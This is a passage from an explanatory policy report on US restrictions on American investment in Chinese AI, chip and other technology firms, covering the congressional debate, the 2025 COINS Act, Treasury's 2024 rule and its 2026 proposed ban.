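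Feddo was also less committed to a list alone than his place in the debate suggests. He thought some combination of approaches would probably be most effective. One of his options was a sector rule, though sanctions officials would have run it. It would have banned investment in any Chinese company developing a technology that would fall under export controls if the company were in the United States.

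### Can other investors replace American money?

Feddo also argued that money is fungible, so if Americans stopped investing, Europeans, other Asian investors or the Chinese government could be expected to replace them. He called the data on American venture capital in China "thin".

The 37 percent share that Cornyn cited in the Senate comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It counts the full value of every funding round with at least one American investor, so a $10 million American investment in a $100 million round would add $100 million to the total. These rounds came to $40.2 billion. The researchers did not know how much of that money came from Americans, but the American share was probably well below 37 percent. Americans took part in 17 percent of the deals.

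The House select committee's report gives a narrower figure that covers only the five American venture capital firms it examined. Barr told the July 2025 hearing that these firms had put more than $1.9 billion into AI companies.

More recent figures suggest that foreigners now provide little of the venture capital for Chinese AI. The OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026) reports that Chinese companies attracted $13.9 billion of AI venture capital in 2025, or 5 percent of the world total, compared with $194 billion for American companies. Crowdfund Insider's *China's AI Venture Market Continues to Consolidate around Key Sectors*, using data from the research firm PitchBook, reports that foreign investors accounted for 7.1 percent of the value of Chinese AI deals that year, down from peaks near 10 percent. If the two sources count roughly the same deals,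 foreigners invested about $1 billion in total, and Americans only part of that.

It's harder to say whether anyone replaced the money that left. Early-stage investment in Chinese AI fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (2026). That may be because young companies could not find other backers, but China's economy also slowed over that period, and Treasury's limits took effect only in January 2025. Government-backed investors took part in more than 140 AI deals in 2025, a sharp increase. This fits Feddo's prediction that the Chinese state would step in, though it might have done so anyway.

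Supporters of restrictions argued that, whatever these figures showed, American investors' expertise mattered more than their cash. Kilcrease gave the example of a chip factory, whose managers must handle complicated supply chains, keep skilled workers and find a strategy for a very competitive market. Few companies can do all this. At the July 2025 hearing Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said China was putting so much capital into chips that it did not know how to spend it sensibly. Bauerle Danzman agreed that China wanted American investors for their know-how.

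If this is right, the fact that money is replaceable is an argument against restricting passive investment but not venture deals. It also weakens one of Barr's points, because someone who buys a Chinese company's shares on an exchange provides no expertise and is easy to replace. McCaul's exception for publicly traded shares may therefore have given up little. But nobody had measured how much the expertise was worth. Kilcrease thought other countries could supply that too, and therefore wanted Washington to persuade its allies to adopt similar limits.

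### Kilcrease's warning and her proposal

Kilcrease urged "strategic restraint" on blocking sanctions, especially outside an active conflict. Blocking sanctions push a company out of much of the world's financial system, because so much international business uses dollars. That is a far larger step than stopping Americans from investing in the company. She judged that America's economic leverage over China was modest overall and strongest in finance. If Washington used that leverage too early, Beijing would work harder on payment systems that avoid the dollar, and sanctions would be weaker in a later crisis, when the United States might need them more.

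She also thought allies were very unlikely to impose matching sanctions. Hill had argued nearly the opposite two weeks earlier, saying that adding a company to OFAC's list would give the United States some influence over other G7 countries. The disagreement is partly about who has to cooperate. A European bank may drop a sanctioned Chinese company to protect its access to dollars even if its government objects, but a government that objects is less likely to adopt its own investment limits.

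Her alternative used both approaches without relying on blocking sanctions. Americans would have to report deals involving sensitive technologies and could not invest in Chinese companies working on certain military items, advanced chips or the most powerful AI systems. She suggested defining those systems partly by computing power. As under Biden's order, Treasury would not review each deal. It would set clear rules and enforce them, much as it does with sanctions, which partly addresses Feddo's concern about bureaucracy.

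Kilcrease would also have extended Treasury's blacklist from publicly traded securities to every kind of investment, including private deals, and let Treasury add companies for developing sensitive technologies. Like McCaul, she thought a list alone would react too late. But a wider blacklist would have stopped American money and advice from reaching a named company without cutting off its phone contracts or bank accounts. It was probably the most proportionate of the proposals before the committee, though it would not have achieved Barr's aim of deterring foreign investors.

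### The committee under Hill

By July 2025 Barr was arguing openly for both sanctions and bans on sensitive technologies. Export Compliance Daily reported in May that his FIGHT China Act would cover more AI models than Treasury's rule and also authorize sanctions. At the subcommittee hearing on 16 July, he asked Reissaus whether combining "time-tested sanctions" with technology bans was the best way to stop harmful investment without blocking other investment. Reissaus did not endorse the idea. He said the choice depended on whether Congress was worried about the money itself or the help that came with it. He added that many in the private sector did not understand which problem the government was trying to solve.

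Other Republicans still preferred naming specific companies. Williams complained that Treasury's rule made investors judge deals for themselves without a published list of restricted companies. Davidson asked how a sector rule should treat a company like Amazon, which has a sensitive cloud computing business and an ordinary air cargo business, and remarked that OFAC "does get pretty precise". Hill was not listed among the members present, but he submitted for the record a law firm's review of the rule's first six months. Joyce Beatty of Ohio, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out that Treasury had not yet issued its own report on the program, so members did not know how many deals investors had reported or abandoned.

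## How the 2025 law and Treasury's rule combine the two approaches

The COINS Act as enacted kept both halves of the December 2024 compromise. Subtitle B authorizes sanctions on named Chinese companies, and Subtitle C sets up a program that restricts investment in particular technologies. But Congress softened the sanctions and left most of the program's details to Treasury. Both subtitles expire on 18 December 2032, seven years after Trump signed the act.

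### Sanctions that only restrict investment

Under Subtitle B, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on Investments*, the president may bar Americans from buying significant amounts of a company's shares or debt. The company must have close ties to China and must have knowingly engaged in "significant operations" in China's defense or surveillance technology sector. This test is close to the one in the amended H.R. 760, but the consequences are much milder. The law firm Covington (2025) pointed out that the December 2024 text would have authorized full blocking sanctions. The enacted version doesn't freeze a company's assets or stop Americans from trading with it.

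The result looks more like Kilcrease's wider investment blacklist than like Barr's bill, and it would probably do little to deter foreign investors. A president could still go further by using IEEPA directly, because Subtitle B leaves his existing powers intact. Covington concluded that the sanctions provisions largely repeat those powers and mainly put pressure on the executive branch to justify its choices.

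The pressure comes from two sets of reports. By 18 December 2026, and every year after that, the president must tell Congress whether any company on Treasury's investment blacklist meets the Subtitle B test. By December 2027, and every two years after that, he must report whether Chinese companies on five other lists belong on the blacklist. Those lists include Commerce's Entity List and the Pentagon's 1260H list. Barr had wanted Treasury to explain itself every year. The act doesn't require the president to give reasons for his yearly answer about the blacklisted companies, or to sanction any company that meets the test.

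### What the act leaves to Treasury

A nonbinding section of the act gives McCaul's reason for restricting technologies, which is that "countless known and unknown entities" are developing them for America's adversaries. The act also covers the same five sectors as H.R. 6349: semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, high-performance computing and hypersonics.

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* apply Subtitle C to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros". Covington expected the additional countries to have little effect, since Americans already have few investments there because of other US sanctions.

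The December 2024 text set thresholds for AI models and chips. The enacted version has none, so Treasury decides which AI systems to cover, as the president would have under McCaul's bill. Treasury can also add sectors after consulting Congress and taking public comments.

Bans remain optional, since Treasury "may" prohibit investments in the most sensitive technologies. But the U.S. Code's *Notification on investments* obliges it to require reports on any covered deal it hasn't banned, and investors must file these within 30 days of completing the deal. The act's 450-day deadline, 13 March 2027, applies to the reporting rules, and Congress set no deadline for bans.

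The exceptions are broad:

- publicly traded securities and registered investment funds;
- deals and passive fund stakes below limits that Treasury sets;
- many transfers from an American company to its own Chinese subsidiary;
- ordinary banking services, including underwriting;
- deals completed before 18 December 2025.

Treasury can also exempt a deal in the national interest.

Some provisions respond to investors' complaints about having to interpret the rules alone. In Covington's experience, investors' greatest difficulty during the first 11 months of the 2024 rule was that they couldn't get Treasury to answer questions about particular deals. Treasury must now offer confidential, nonbinding feedback on whether a deal falls under a ban. It may also publish a database of companies that work on restricted technologies. The database would resemble the list Roger Williams had asked for,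 but it would not be exhaustive, so investors couldn't assume that an unlisted company does no such work.

Congress authorized $150 million a year for the first two years, six times the sum in H.R. 6349. Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) compares this with CFIUS's budget of about $45 million in fiscal 2025. Pottinger had expected a sector rule to need fewer analysts than a list, but Congress evidently still expected it to need substantial funding.

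### Which committee oversees the program

Subtitle C became Title VIII of the Defense Production Act. The Financial Services Committee has always had jurisdiction over that act, as Levin (2025) testified at a hearing on it. A bill to tighten the sector rules, or to extend them beyond 2032, would therefore normally go to that committee, which McHenry used to chair.

This has already had a small practical effect. In April 2026 the Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a rewrite of the Defense Production Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would renumber the outbound investment title from VIII to IV, according to a summary by congress.wiki (2026). The renumbering is a formality, but a later rewrite of the Act could change the title's substance.

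Foreign Affairs keeps a smaller role. Treasury must consult it before adding a sector and notify it within five business days of exempting a deal from a ban. The committee also receives the reports on sanctions and still oversees IEEPA. So McCaul's preferred approach became law, but mostly under the other committee's supervision.

### The 2024 rule and its record

Treasury's first regulations remain in force until it replaces them. The final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, sorts Chinese AI developers by how much computing power they use to train their systems and by what the systems are for.

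Americans may not invest in a company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>24</sup> if the training data are mainly biological sequences, such as DNA. They also may not invest in a company whose AI, however small, is exclusively designed or intended for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance.

Americans can make other deals legally if they report them to Treasury. These involve models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, systems designed for military or surveillance use among other purposes, and systems intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or the control of robots. Americans can invest in any other AI company without telling Treasury. The final rule dropped the "primarily" test that Feddo had criticized, but it depends on what the company intends, which may be no easier to find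 out.

Treasury received about 100 notifications of investments in chips and AI in the program's first 21 months or so, according to its new proposal, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). Venture capital firms, asset managers, banks and individual investors filed about five a month. The total is hard to interpret. Investors may have abandoned many deals because of the rule, but American investment in Chinese technology may also have been falling anyway, and some investors may not have reported their deals. Treasury had also been watching for deals that might be illegal or unreported.

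Treasury has announced one penalty, a $200,000 fine against Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play. Newsroom America's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), which reproduces the department's announcement, says that a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots, in April 2025. Amidi did not report the investment. Treasury imposed the fine in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty for Violation of the Outbound Investment Security* (2026). The fine was more than twice the value of the investment, although the deal would have been legal if Amidi had filed the notification. The case shows that Treasury will pursue small violations, but not how well it can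 detect a banned deal that someone is trying to hide.

### A flat ban on AI

Treasury issued its proposed replacement on 22 October 2026. The main change would be to drop the computing thresholds and the distinctions between uses. The new rule would bar Americans from making covered investments in any Chinese company that develops a "super intelligence system".

The name "superintelligence" is misleading because in AI research it usually means a system far more capable than people. Treasury's proposed rule uses it in place of "AI" because Trump prefers it, according to an Associated Press story by Wiseman and Tang (2026), *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) explains that the definition covers anything that runs on a model, including software agents, industrial robots, self-driving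 vehicles and drones. Rhodium, a research firm that follows China's economy, attributes the change to the speed of AI development, which has made it hard to identify the advanced models by any single measure.

The proposed flat ban would largely settle the argument between Hill and McCaul's witnesses about definitions, but only by covering almost everything, including a Chinese company that built Harrell's hotel chatbot. Investors would no longer need to know how much computing a start-up had used or what the police did with its software. They would still have to work out whether the company develops AI or only uses someone else's, which may be difficult when so much software contains a model.

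Banning every AI deal would also leave Treasury with few or none of the reports that Harrell had expected to alert officials to unnoticed start-ups. Opponents could also cite the act's provision that Treasury should, where practicable, adopt the "least burdensome alternative" that achieves its aims. That wording leaves Treasury a good deal of discretion, but it would need some justification for applying the same rule to a shopping app's recommendation system and a missile guidance system.

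Treasury also used its power to add sectors, and proposed adding biotechnology. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), the sector would include dangerous toxins and explosives, but also brain-computer interfaces and the use of biological systems to make medicines and biofuels. Rhodium Group had expected Treasury to start by requiring reports on biotechnology deals to learn about the risks, and perhaps to ban a few narrow types. Instead, Treasury proposed bans across much of the field, mostly without technical thresholds. The proposal also covers robots as AI, so it would reach both fields that Pottinger had wanted Congress to add.

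For chips, by contrast, Treasury kept the two tiers. The banned group would grow to include high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI processors need, and some optical components for data centers. Investors could still fund companies that make older chips if they reported the deals.

### Manus and the test of Chinese control

A ban on investing in Chinese companies also depends on deciding which companies are Chinese. The 2024 rule covers companies that are based or organized in China or at least half Chinese-owned. Treasury had trouble applying it to Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. In 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led its $75 million funding round. Foreign Investment Watch (2025), which described Manus as based in Beijing, wrote that Treasury had reportedly contacted Benchmark about the deal. Manus moved its legal home to Singapore, and Rhodium Group writes that Treasury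 then struggled to justify its review.

The act extended coverage to companies "subject to the direction or control" of China or of Chinese companies. Covington gave the example of a chipmaker in which a Chinese firm has a 15 percent stake and a board seat. The 2024 rule would not normally cover that chipmaker, but under the act an investor would need to check whether the Chinese shareholder directs it.

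Under Treasury's proposal, a company would count as Chinese if a Chinese company, citizen or government body could direct its management, whether through voting shares, a contract or some other means. It would also count as Chinese if its main business activities were in China, wherever it had its headquarters. Rhodium thinks Treasury probably wrote this second test to prevent another case like Manus. The test would also cover many Chinese biotechnology firms registered in the Cayman Islands.

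This makes it harder to escape the rules by moving abroad, but it also means investors will have to look for informal understandings, such as one between a founder in Singapore and a backer in Shenzhen. These are much harder to discover than the terms of a written contract, which may be easy to check if the company hands it over. The more broadly Treasury defines control, the more often investors will have to look for them.

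The proposal would also require American executives at foreign companies to report certain deals they direct, whereas the 2024 rule only required them to stay out of banned ones. Investments of $50,000 or less would be exempt. Amidi's $92,478 stake in Noematrix would have exceeded that limit, and the flat ban on AI investments would have made the investment illegal.

### Where company lists still matter

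The proposal also uses lists of companies in a way that neither committee's bill did. A reportable deal becomes illegal if the target is on a specified government list. The 2024 rule already applies this ban to companies on the Entity List, Treasury's blacklist and a few other lists. The proposal would add the 1260H list and a forthcoming list of biotechnology companies of concern. According to Rhodium Group, the ban would also apply if one of the target's affiliates or subsidiaries was on a list.

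Adding the 1260H list reduces Treasury's control over which companies to name, because the Pentagon keeps that list. The Pentagon could stop an investment by listing a company, even if Treasury remained as reluctant to name companies as McCaul had found it. But a listed company would face the ban only if it also worked in a covered sector, so a shipbuilder with close military ties might be unaffected.

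### A $20 million investment under three sets of rules

Suppose an American venture fund wants to invest $20 million in the start-up from the earlier example, a private company in China that sells image recognition software to shopping malls and a few police departments. The start-up is not on any government list. The fund is also considering a private Chinese maker of older chips, which is on only one government list, the 1260H list.

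| | AI start-up | Listed maker of older chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions list, as in H.R. 760 | Legal unless Treasury names it | Legal unless Treasury names it |
| 2024 rule | Depends on computing and intended use | Legal, but the fund must report it |
| 2026 proposed rule | Banned | Banned |

Under H.R. 760, the start-up would probably have faced little risk, because Treasury would have needed to notice it and find that a few police contracts amounted to "significant operations" in surveillance technology. The chipmaker would have been more exposed, since Treasury was to check the 1260H list, among other sources. The fund could still have invested until Treasury reached a decision.

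The 2024 rule requires the fund to investigate the start-up. If the company trained its model with fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and intends the software only for ordinary security in malls, the fund needn't report the deal. If the model is larger, the fund might have to report it. If the company intends the police to use its software for mass surveillance, the deal is illegal whatever the model's size. The fund can invest in the chipmaker, because the 1260H list doesn't trigger a ban under this rule, but it must notify Treasury.

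Under the proposal, the fund could not invest in either company. The start-up would fall under the sector ban because it develops AI. The chipmaker's products alone would only require the fund to report the deal, but the deal would be banned because the company is on the 1260H list. If the Pentagon removed it from the list, the deal would be legal. If the chipmaker's shares were traded on a stock exchange, the fund could generally buy them there even while the company was listed under 1260H, because the exception for publicly traded securities would still apply.

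### Reactions and timetable

Most early reactions came from lawyers and analysts. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favors a hard line on China, told Wiseman and Tang that the proposal "sends an important signal to markets". Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, said it would require "more substantial compliance programs". His firm has an interest in selling advice on such programs, but the wider control test alone makes his prediction likely to prove right.

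The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that American business groups had supported the existing program's narrow approach, while worrying that foreign companies would take any business Americans lost in China. The proposal is much broader. Rhodium Group describes a similar concern inside Treasury that American drug companies would lose access to Chinese research while European competitors kept theirs. Rhodium expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt matching rules, but they may find it hard to accept a ban that covers both missiles and medicines.

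Rhodium also sees the proposal as a sign that rivalry over technology limits how far Trump will go in making deals with China. It calls the truce between the two countries shaky and notes that Beijing is building up its own outbound restrictions. A founder who wants to move a Chinese AI company abroad and take American money could therefore face obstacles from both governments.

Treasury is taking public comments on the proposal until 7 December 2026. It then has only about three months to consider them and finish the rule before the deadline of 13 March 2027, although Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official now at the law firm King & Spalding, called the proposal "just the first step in a fairly long process". Investors may have somewhat longer than Treasury, because the act requires it to give them a reasonable time to comply.
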